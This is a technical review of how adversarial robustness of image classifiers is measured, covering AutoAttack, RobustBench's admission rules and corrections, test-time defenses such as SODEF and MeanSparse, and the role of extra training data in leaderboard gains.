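Square Attack is most useful when a network's gradients are a poor guide for finding adversarial examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, but they used ℓ2 changes of size up to 2, a setting in which earlier work had found gradient masking. PGD with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 59.8%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. Unlike RayS, which uses only the predicted label, Square Attack also uses the network's scores,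 which show whether a change has brought the input closer to being misclassified.

### How the four attacks run together

AutoAttack runs the attacks in this order:

| Attack | Uses gradients | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | yes | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | yes | 9 targets, 100 iterations each |
| Targeted FAB | yes | 9 targets, 100 iterations each |
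| Square Attack | no | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes that the model scores highest on the unmodified image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes per image, so the attack targets all of them. On ImageNet it skips 990 of the 999 wrong classes, though an attack aimed at one class may still cause the model to predict another.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, as Croce and colleagues explain. This saves time on weak models, because the early attacks break most of the images. An image that survives to the end has withstood 1,900 iterations of the gradient-based attacks and 5,000 random trials.

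AutoAttack counts an image as an error if any of its four attacks succeeds on it, so robust accuracy can be lower than under even the strongest single attack. On one network, robust accuracy was 29.10% under targeted FAB alone and 29.73% under the targeted DLR attack alone, but 26.93% under all four attacks together.

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every deterministic model, dataset and norm. According to Croce and Hein, it takes about as much computation in total as designers had used, on average, to test their own defenses.

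Researchers still use the same four attacks, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes them as the basis for its tests. Some save time with a lighter version, which makes scores harder to compare. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak to matter for its models, cuts the iterations from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's, which is enough to change a model's rank.

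### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Forty-nine of the models were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same picture. For 48 of these, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Some of the designers had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues and had still overestimated how robust their defenses were.

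The one exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack measured 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000. Qin and colleagues had tested their network unusually hard, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

The following table shows each network's accuracy, in percent, under each attack alone and under all four together. Manifold mapping was tested on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, and the other networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

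| Defense | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
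| Jacobian regularization | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| New loss function (Pang and colleagues) | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Manifold mapping | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.25 |

The attacks gave nearly the same results on ordinary adversarial training, except for Square Attack, which was weaker. On the other defenses, the result depended heavily on which attack was used. Square Attack did best on the k-winners-take-all network, whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, while FAB broke no images. But Square Attack missed most of the errors in the network with Jacobian regularization, where both versions of Auto-PGD brought accuracy close to zero.

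Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. Used alone, it would have lowered the robust accuracy reported by the designers for 45 of the 49 models, and it was never more than 12 percentage points worse than the best attack. Each of the other three was at least 58 points worse than the best attack on at least one model. Square Attack lowered the reported accuracy of only 17 models, but these included all nine MNIST models.

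The results also changed the order of the defenses. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at the budget of 8/255. The highest published figure was 68.7%, for adversarial interpolation, followed by 66.9% for one of the networks with bilateral adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced these to 36.45% and 26.93%, which ranked 17th and 22nd. RayS had already reduced adversarial interpolation to 46.9%. Seven of the 25 models had published figures above the 47.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network but fell below it under AutoAttack. Anyone who chose the defense with the highest published figure in 2019 would therefore have got a less robust model than a method from 2017 provided.

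Nearly all the top defenses were variants of adversarial training. The leader, by Carmon and colleagues, used additional training images. Its robust accuracy was 59.53% under AutoAttack, down from a reported 62.5%.

Croce and Hein changed the attack for randomized defenses, which can classify the same image differently each time. For most of these defenses, they averaged 20 gradients before each step of Auto-PGD, dropped FAB, and had Square Attack keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 trials. They also used untargeted losses. Cross-entropy worked best, probably because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after the first mistake. That makes an error more likely on the next random draw.

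They ran nine tests on six such models, and in all nine, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in seven tests and 25 in three. An energy-based classifier called JEM-10 fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. A defense that combines adversarial training with removing and reconstructing parts of the image fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. The smallest drop at the 8/255 budget was from 51.48% to 45.56%, for an ensemble of networks with added noise.

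### How much the re-evaluation proved

AutoAttack provides very strong evidence against the high scores of the models it tested, because the networks actually made the errors it found, regardless of how their defenses work.

The reductions are an inexact measure of how far designers had overclaimed. The median reduction was about 4 points, and some designers had used only part of the test set. With 1,000 images, chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by a point or two. Croce and Hein also had to retrain three of the 49 models from the designers' code, and the retrained copies may have been weaker than the originals. Two of these, the networks with Jacobian regularization and manifold mapping, are among the 13 models with reductions above 10 points. Neither chance nor retraining could explain the general pattern.

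The remaining scores are harder to judge because they are still upper bounds, but a few models allow a check. One MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, which overstates the true figure by at most 0.64 points. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 88.50%, compared with 88.00% after four years of submissions to their public challenge. For models like these, a fixed attack does nearly as well as long, specialized effort.

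For the k-winners-take-all defense, AutoAttack showed that the published robust accuracy of 52.4% was far too high, but its own figure of 18.50% was also well above the true value. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice the queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. They accordingly proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense" and said that it was not the ultimate attack.

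AutoAttack's output does not show how far a score lies above the true robust accuracy, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They assembled a large pool of newer attacks and measured how close AutoAttack comes to the best result from the whole pool, over a range of budgets. Under the ℓ∞ norm, their strongest selection from the pool matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models they had set aside for testing. The margins were small, since AutoAttack already reached more than 98% of the best possible value on their index for each of those models. This is reassuring about existing attacks, but it cannot rule out a better one.

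The 2020 results are also a limited guide to later scores, because those defenses predate AutoAttack, while later designers could build models to withstand it.

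## Which defenses can be ranked, and where the fixed attack still errs

A fixed attack gives useful scores only for models it can search properly. The maintainers of RobustBench therefore restrict which classifiers may enter and let anyone lower a model's score by submitting a stronger attack. Most scores on the board are close to the lowest that other attacks can achieve. The few exceptions include several models near the top.

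### The admission rules

Croce and colleagues consider a model eligible for ranking only if its gradients are generally non-zero, it always gives the same output for the same picture, and it runs no optimization loop while it classifies.

The condition on gradients excludes classifiers that round pixel values to a few levels, as thermometer encoding does. Attacks that don't use gradients still work on these classifiers, but usually less well. Smooth substitutes for the rounding step are hard to standardize because someone has to choose a suitable one for each defense. Croce and colleagues say they knew of no defense that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

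Averaging the gradient over many random draws does not always defeat a randomized model. The score is also ambiguous, because the model may label the same altered picture "frog" on one run and "cat" on the next. Measuring robust accuracy for such models requires a new definition.

An optimization loop in a defense makes the gradient very hard or extremely compute-intensive to calculate. Successful attacks on such defenses usually depend on loss functions handwritten for each one.

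Entries also need a public paper, and the designers must give the maintainers the trained model, though they don't have to publish it. Designers who have run AutoAttack themselves can get a temporary listing without sharing the model, but the maintainers mark the listing as unverified and may remove it later.

Croce and colleagues prioritized reliable scores over openness to every kind of defense. They acknowledged that this could bias the leaderboard, and promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests became available for the excluded models. They also acknowledged that randomness can improve robustness and help to prove it. Adversarial training dominates the leaderboard, but the leaderboard admits only models that a standard attack can test, so some excluded approach might do better.

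### How the excluded defenses fared

Independent tests had already shown that many quantized and randomized defenses, including thermometer encoding and random resizing, were weaker than reported. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined defenses that run an optimization or a similar repeated procedure on each picture they classify. Some purify the picture, altering it to remove a possible perturbation before an ordinary classifier labels it. Others adjust the classifier to suit the picture.

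The team examined nine such defenses, and the table covers the eight it tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The fourth column gives the accuracy of the underlying classifier without the extra procedure, and the last shows how much longer classification takes with the procedure.

| Defense | Designers' figure | After re-evaluation | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
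| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Purification by a counter-attack | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Purification with one gradient step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

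The ninth defense corrects a network's internal values layer by layer. The team tested it at the much smaller budget of 2/255, where it kept 5.6% accuracy.

In four cases the classifier was slightly less robust with the extra procedure than without it. Most of the tests used 1,000 images, so a difference of one or two percentage points is only 10 or 20 images. These results therefore only weakly suggest that the procedure does harm, and they give no evidence that it helps.

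The anti-adversary defense shows how a large gain can be entirely an artifact. It changes each picture to make the classifier more confident in the answer it would already give. This rarely changes the answer, so the boundaries between classes stay where they were. But the classifier's confidence is now high almost everywhere, which flattens the loss that PGD climbs and also makes black-box attacks that use the scores less effective. RayS, which uses only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with and without the defense.

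Score-based purification adds random noise to the picture, removes noise in ten small steps with a generative model, and averages the classifier's answers over ten such runs. Its designers had attacked it with a rough substitute for the gradient. Croce, Gowal and colleagues pointed out that the real gradient could be computed. They computed it, averaged it over 200 random draws, and cut accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%. An undefended classifier keeps 0%, so purification offers some protection. But 33.7% is about ten points below what RobustBench lists for the adversarial training of 2017, and purification takes 176 times as long to run as the classifier alone.

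Some of the inflated figures came from designers using AutoAttack in a way it was not built for. They ran it on the underlying classifier and then fed the resulting pictures to the full defense. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model on a picture, it returns the original unchanged, so if the underlying classifier is already robust, most of the "attacked" pictures are clean. This explains why accuracy in the paper on contrastive purification was higher under AutoAttack (67.79%) than under a much simpler attack (63.83%).

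The most effective attack differed from defense to defense, although these attacks all combined known techniques. No fixed attack would have ranked all nine defenses correctly, which supports keeping these models off the leaderboard. As a result, designers of such defenses still choose their own tests, as everyone did before 2020.

### Checks on the models that enter

The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on models that meet the conditions, rather than relying on the designers' figures. They also watch for signs that the attack has failed.

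Croce and colleagues got their main warning sign from the k-winners-take-all network. After the gradient-based attacks had finished, Square Attack lowered the network's accuracy by more than ten points, which pointed to masked gradients. When they reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points, or more than 20 of the 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. RobustBench marks flagged entries as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers try further attacks and invite others to do the same. AutoAttack also warns if a model appears to break the admission rules.

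Even 7.40% is probably too high. RobustBench notes that a tailored attack on a different k-winners-take-all network, this one adversarially trained, reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board also lists the warning as "unknown" for about a third of its entries, mostly older ones.

The column for the best known robust accuracy can show errors that the warning doesn't flag, if somebody submits a stronger attack. Croce and colleagues have also said they will replace AutoAttack if another attack without settings to tune consistently beats it on many models using a similar amount of computation.

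### How much stronger attacks gain

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board had 99 rows, including the undefended network. The two robust accuracy figures differed in 16 rows, and in 11 of those the difference was between 0.01 and 0.13 points. All 11 small corrections came from designers who had tested their own models with AutoAttack and one other attack.

The other 83 rows are weaker evidence than they look, because two identical figures may mean either that several people attacked the model and failed to improve on AutoAttack or that nobody submitted anything. Studies that run a new attack on many models give a better idea of how much AutoAttack misses.

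Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, looked for errors in how AutoAttack chooses its targets. On datasets with more than ten classes, AutoAttack targets only the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are not always the easiest to reach. If a class's score hardly responds to changes in the image, the attacker may need a larger change to reach it than to reach a class whose score starts lower but rises faster.

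MALT therefore ranks the candidate classes by distance divided by speed. If the model currently assigns the picture to class $\ell$, each other class *j* gets the value

$$\frac{N_\ell(x) - N_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla N_\ell(x) - \nabla N_j(x) \rVert}$$

where *N* stands for the model's scores. The numerator is the gap that the attack has to close, and the denominator measures how fast a change in the picture can close it. For a classifier whose scores are straight-line functions of the input, the class with the smallest value is exactly the one that needs the smallest change in ℓ2 norm. FAB uses the same reasoning at every step, while MALT applies it once, at the unmodified picture. It calculates the value for the 100 highest-scoring classes and runs Auto-PGD against the best nine.

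For two of the ImageNet images that AutoAttack failed to break, the target class that worked had only the 18th highest score in one case and the 52nd in the other. But such images are rare. Robust accuracy under MALT was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack on four CIFAR-100 models, and 0.02 to 0.06 points lower on five ImageNet models. The ImageNet test uses 5,000 images, so the difference there is one to three images per model.

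MALT also broke every picture that AutoAttack broke, although it runs only one of AutoAttack's four components. It needs about 1,900 passes through the network for the most resistant pictures, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack, and it ran about five times faster on ImageNet. So for ordinary adversarially trained models, FAB and Square Attack seem to add almost nothing to the score, and they are useful for exposing unusual models. The close agreement is weaker evidence about errors that both methods would make, since MALT relies on the same Auto-PGD and the same loss.

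Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, varied the set of attacks instead. Their method, AutoAE, assembles an ensemble automatically from a pool of known attacks. Let $Q(E)$ be the share of pictures that at least one attack in the ensemble *E* breaks. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack *A*, run for *t* steps, that maximizes

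$$\frac{Q(E \cup \{(A,t)\}) - Q(E)}{t}.$$

It adds whatever breaks the most additional pictures per step of computation, and stops when no addition helps or the total would exceed 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting ensemble's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any ensemble from the same pool could achieve in the same number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the model and pictures used to build the ensemble.

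They built one ensemble for each norm, each using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network for the ℓ∞ norm ranked only 49th on its board. They then ran the two ensembles unchanged on 45 of the best models on RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points lower robust accuracy was under AutoAE than under AutoAttack.

| Board | Models | Median difference | Largest difference |
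|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 0.055 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 0 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the differences are tiny, apart from one unexplained case under the ℓ2 norm. They are larger on ImageNet, but software differences may account for part of that. Liu and colleagues compared their results with the figures listed on the leaderboard instead of rerunning AutoAttack. Melamed and colleagues reran it and found that newer versions of the Python libraries changed the ImageNet scores. They measured 59.90% for a model listed at 59.56%, a shift several times as large as any gain from MALT.

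Liu and colleagues report that an ensemble of attacks built specifically against the model then leading the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board cut the model's accuracy to 46.3%, about 20 points below the 66.53% left by their general ensemble. This would be alarming if it held, but they give no details. The figure is hard to believe because the new ensemble drew on the same pool of attacks as the old one, and RobustBench still listed 66.56% for the model four years later.

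Small errors can still change the ranking, since many entries differ by only a few images. The models in 35th and 36th place on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board are listed at 59.64% and 59.53%, but AutoAE measured 59.18% and 59.38%, which reverses their order. The best known figure on the board is not always the lowest published one, because it reflects only results that someone has submitted and the maintainers have accepted. In 2026, the board's best known figures still left out most of AutoAE's results from 2022.

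### SODEF

Only five CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entries have a larger gap between their two figures. The smallest gap, 0.37 points, belongs to MixedNUTS, which blends two classifiers and ranks sixth. Its lower figure comes from its designers' own adaptive attack. The largest gap, 11.10 points, belongs to k-winners-take-all. The other three belong to SODEF and two versions of MeanSparse, each of which had seemed to improve a model that was already among the best.

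SODEF takes a robust network, removes its last layer and passes the network's internal features through a differential equation before the final classification. The equation has stable equilibrium points, and features that start close together should move towards the same one, so a small disturbance should fade. A numerical solver solves the equation step by step, which makes SODEF a borderline case under the rule against loops. Croce, Gowal and colleagues count it among the test-time defenses, but it is on the leaderboard.

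The version of SODEF on RobustBench builds on a network with a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Under AutoAttack, SODEF scored 71.28%, an apparent gain of almost five points. But its score fell to 64.20% when it was also tested on adversarial images that Auto-PGD had made against the original network. That is below the original network's score, and it put the entry in 16th place.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues found the same pattern in the version of SODEF they tested themselves, which was built on a TRADES network. SODEF's designers had also tried transferring attacks from the underlying network, but they had generated them with AutoAttack. On 1,000 images, attacks generated this way left SODEF with 60.9% accuracy, seven points more than the TRADES network alone. Croce and Gowal's team then used Auto-PGD and kept the most damaging version it found of each image, whether or not that version had fooled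 the TRADES network. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the TRADES network alone. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the same change lowered SODEF's accuracy from 66.8% to 58.2%, again just below that of the original network.

### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, proposed a much simpler addition. They reasoned that small variations of a network's internal features around their average carry little information about the picture but give an attacker room to work. Their operator removes these variations. For a feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set, it computes

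$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A larger α blocks a wider band. Amini and colleagues insert the operator before nearly every activation function of an adversarially trained network. The weights don't change, and the only preparation is one pass over the training data to compute the means and standard deviations.

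Inside the blocked band the output is constant, so its derivative is zero. Amini and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to training with the operator, and it is one reason they add it after training. The zero derivative also hinders an attacker who follows gradients. Features outside the band still let the gradient through, so the network as a whole has one and MeanSparse does not break the rule on gradients outright. But the gradient no longer reflects that a slightly larger change would push a blocked feature out of its band.

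The remedy is to compute the gradient through a smooth substitute for the operator, as Athalye and colleagues did with other defenses in 2018. RobustBench lists the results of Auto-PGD with such a substitute for three MeanSparse models:

| Board | Model without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
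| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add between one and two points to each model's robust accuracy. Under the adaptive attack, the three MeanSparse models scored 0.61, 2.13 and 0.41 points lower than the models they started from. The measured robust accuracies are all upper bounds, so these drops do not strictly prove that MeanSparse does harm, but they remove the evidence that it helps.

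The correction changed which network ranks first on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The board lists the plain network first and its MeanSparse version second, but their order is reversed under AutoAttack. The plain network's listed robust accuracy of 42.66% comes from MALT, an attack that fooled the network on one more image than AutoAttack did.

None of the MeanSparse entries appears to carry the reliability warning, probably because the warning depends on Square Attack breaking pictures that the gradient-based attacks could not. Those are the hardest pictures, and Square Attack is much weaker than the gradient-based attacks on adversarially trained networks. If the warning worked as intended, Square Attack found at most 20 additional errors in the first model of the table, while the adaptive attack found 218. The warning can detect gradients masked badly enough to defeat the white-box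 attacks, but it can miss a gain of a point or two from partial masking.

### Tuning to the attack and selection by it

All the cases above can be explained without assuming that a designer tuned the model to defeat AutoAttack, although a designer could do that. The k-winners-take-all network is older than AutoAttack, so nobody can have tuned it to that attack. Amini and colleagues justify their operator on grounds unrelated to any particular attack.

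Selection can produce the same result without intent. Suppose that a designer tries several versions of a defense. Version *i* has a true robust accuracy $r_i$, and the attack overestimates it by $e_i$, which is never negative. The designer sees only the sum

$$m_i = r_i + e_i$$

and keeps the version for which it is highest. If one version has a true accuracy of 70% and an error of 0.1 points, and another has 69% and an error of 2 points, the second measures 71% and wins. The more versions a designer tries, and the more they differ in how well they hide their errors, the more often the winner owes its place to the attack's failure.

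Amini and colleagues chose α for MeanSparse by searching for the value that gave the highest robustness without much loss of clean accuracy. They measured robustness with Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's components. For the RaWideResNet, accuracy on the test images under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy rose from 73.87% without the MeanSparse operator to 74.74% at α = 0.25, then fell to 72.37% at α = 0.5, and they chose 0.25. A larger α blocks more of the gradient as well as more of the features, and a search guided by Auto-PGD cannot separate the two effects. A search that used an adaptive attack might have led to a different α, or to no operator at all.

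A leaderboard repeats the selection on a larger scale, because the highest measured score gets first place. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, the five highest AutoAttack scores are 75.28%, 73.71%, 72.08%, 71.59% and 71.28%. Three of the five belong to MeanSparse and SODEF, and adaptive attacks lowered all three by more than two points. Among the other 93 robust models, only k-winners-take-all has a gap that large. Some of this concentration may arise because people have more reason to attack a model at the top, but selection would also produce it. The concentration makes AutoAttack least dependable for new records, which often rest on gains of about one point, while AutoAttack overestimated MeanSparse's robust accuracy by between two and three points.

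A median error of a few hundredths on established models is therefore weak evidence that a test will be accurate on the next model to come first, especially if that model adds an unusual component to a previous leader. Ranking such a model first requires both an attack designed for the new component and a comparison with the same network without it. Either check would take far less work than the two months that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues spent on thirteen unrelated defenses, because the weak point is usually the new part.

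### What happened to overclaiming

Among the models the rules admit, large overclaims have become rare. In the 2020 re-evaluation, AutoAttack lowered the published figures of 13 of 49 models by more than ten points. Among later models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, the largest known error in an AutoAttack score is 7.08 points, for SODEF, and the typical known error is zero or a few hundredths of a point. Designers can no longer rise in the ranking by choosing a weak attack, because the maintainers run the same strong attack on every model.

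Corrections still depend on people running adaptive attacks. AutoAttack alone would have put two models with illusory gains in the top three on the CIFAR-10 board. Lowering them required an adaptive attack, as it would have before the leaderboard existed. The Model Zoo makes such attacks easier, but nobody has to run them, and some people keep using the old score after a correction. Bunzel's *VanillaBench*, for instance, still used an uncorrected MeanSparse score in 2026.

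Much less changed for defenses outside the leaderboard's rules. Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined nine test-time defenses, six of which had appeared at leading conferences, and found that the reported robustness of all nine was too high. Reviewers had no common score for these defenses, and the designers' own figures looked excellent beside those on the leaderboard. The 79.2% reported for the anti-adversary defense would still have ranked first on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board in 2026, more than five points ahead of the actual leader.

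## Where the gains in robust accuracy came from

The second premise is that a higher score comes from a better defense, and not just from more data or computation. A score alone cannot show this, because it reflects everything that went into a model. Between 2018 and 2024, the top score on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board rose from 44.04% to 73.71%. Much of the rise up to 2020 came from new training methods. Most of the later rise depended on extra training images, larger networks and more computation.

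### The record from 2018 to 2024

The table shows the main steps, using the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench. It leaves out a few smaller records in between.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Gain in points | Network | Extra images | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | – | WideResNet-34-10 | none | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | 53.08% | 9.04 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | TRADES loss |
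| 2019 | 59.53% | 6.45 | WideResNet-28-10 | real | Extra images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 6.34 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | Larger network, better training settings |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.69 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | Mixing pieces of different pictures |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 4.13 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | Better image generator |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 0.38 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | Redesigned network |
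| 2024 | 73.71% | 2.64 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | More images, larger network |

The largest step came with a new loss function. TRADES needs no extra images, and its entry uses the same network as the one by Mądry and colleagues. It trains the network to minimize

$$L(f(x),\,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term of the loss measures errors on the unmodified image, and the second measures how far an allowed perturbation can shift the network's probabilities. β sets the balance between them. Bartoldson and colleagues still used this loss, with β = 5, for the 2024 record.

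The loss may not account for all nine points. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines. When they stopped near the peak, ordinary adversarial training did about as well as the newer methods. Their entry scores 53.42%, though its network is twice as wide as the TRADES entry's.

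Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, then added 500,000 real pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-10's pictures came from the same collection, so the new ones closely resembled them. Since the new pictures had no CIFAR-10 labels, the team trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used its predictions as labels, and then trained a robust network on both sets.

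The next two records also used extra real images. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, combined them with a much larger network, a smoother activation function and weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's parameters instead of their final values. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, added CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. They found that this kind of data augmentation helps adversarial training when combined with weight averaging.

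In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced the extra real images with 50 million images from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps to produce an image. Other groups had already trained on synthetic images, but this model was newer and produced better ones. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) raised the score a little further by changing the network's design. The 2024 record returned to a standard WideResNet and used six times as many synthetic images.

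### Holding the network fixed

Several things changed at once in most of these steps. Comparing entries that share an architecture removes one of them.

WideResNet-34-10 has the longest history on the board. Without extra images of any kind, its best score rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020, 56.94% in 2021 and 58.04% in 2022. Neither the network nor the data changed, so these 14 points came from better training. Twelve of them came by 2020. After that, the best score for this network rose by less than two points, while the overall record rose by almost eight. Two entries from 2024 scored below the 2022 best, at 57.30% and 57.09%.

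Using a larger network does little to make up for a lack of extra images. The best score for any network trained without them is 58.09%, which ranks 38th. All 37 entries above it used extra images, real or synthetic, or started from a network trained on them. One of the 37, a PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images, scores 58.50%, though it is far smaller than a WideResNet-70-16.

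WideResNet-70-16 shows the effect of the images more directly:

| Year | Extra images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 70.69% |

The middle rows come from Rebuffi and colleagues and from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021). Robust accuracy rose by less than two points with a hundred times as many images. It then rose by more than four points with half as many images, which were of higher quality.

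But the rows differ in more than their images. For example, the 2021 entry with 1 million images also used CutMix, so the first gain of seven points isn't all due to data. Comparisons within a paper are cleaner because the same team usually keeps its other settings similar. Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra real images and got 65.87% and 57.14%, a difference of 8.73 points. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, by Cui, Tian and colleagues, has an entry at 57.09% without extra images and another at 67.73% with 20 million synthetic ones, a difference of 10.64 points even though the second network is shallower.

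Network size matters more when there are more images to learn from. With the *LAS-AT* training method of 2022 and no extra images, moving from WideResNet-34-10 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 added 1.35 points. Moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 3.11 points with extra real images in the 2020 paper and 2.72 points with 100 million synthetic images in the 2021 paper. The starting networks differ slightly, but the pattern suggests that a larger network adds little when it trains only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images. Good data can also make up for a smaller network. The WideResNet-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million synthetic images scores 67.31%, more than any earlier WideResNet-70-16.

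Architecture can also improve robust accuracy at a given network size. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that a redesigned building block beat the standard WideResNet block by about three points of robust accuracy across several datasets, attacks and network sizes. It also recommends a depth-to-width ratio of 7 to 3. The leaderboard was meant to reveal ideas like these, but the paper's entry also uses extra real images, so its score of 65.79% doesn't show how much the block contributed.

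None of these comparisons fully separates the effects of data and computation. A network trained on 100 million images usually trains for longer than one trained on 50,000. On the small set, longer training soon leads to overfitting, so extra images may help partly by making long training worthwhile. Teams also select their best results to submit. A controlled experiment would vary one factor at a time and report every run.

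### What "no extra data" means

Croce and colleagues ask designers to fill in the extra-data field when they submit a model. In practice, the field records whether a model used additional real images. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, 22 entries trained on between 1 million and 300 million synthetic images, and all are marked as using no extra data. Researchers use the term the same way elsewhere. For example, *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) uses "extra data" to mean the dataset that Carmon and colleagues introduced.

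The argument for the cross is that the generator was trained on nothing beyond CIFAR-10. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues used generators trained only on the original training set, and Wang and colleagues also avoided outside datasets. On this view, synthetic images are an elaborate form of data augmentation, like flipping or cropping a picture, and they provide many more variations of what the training set already contains without adding new facts about frogs or trucks.

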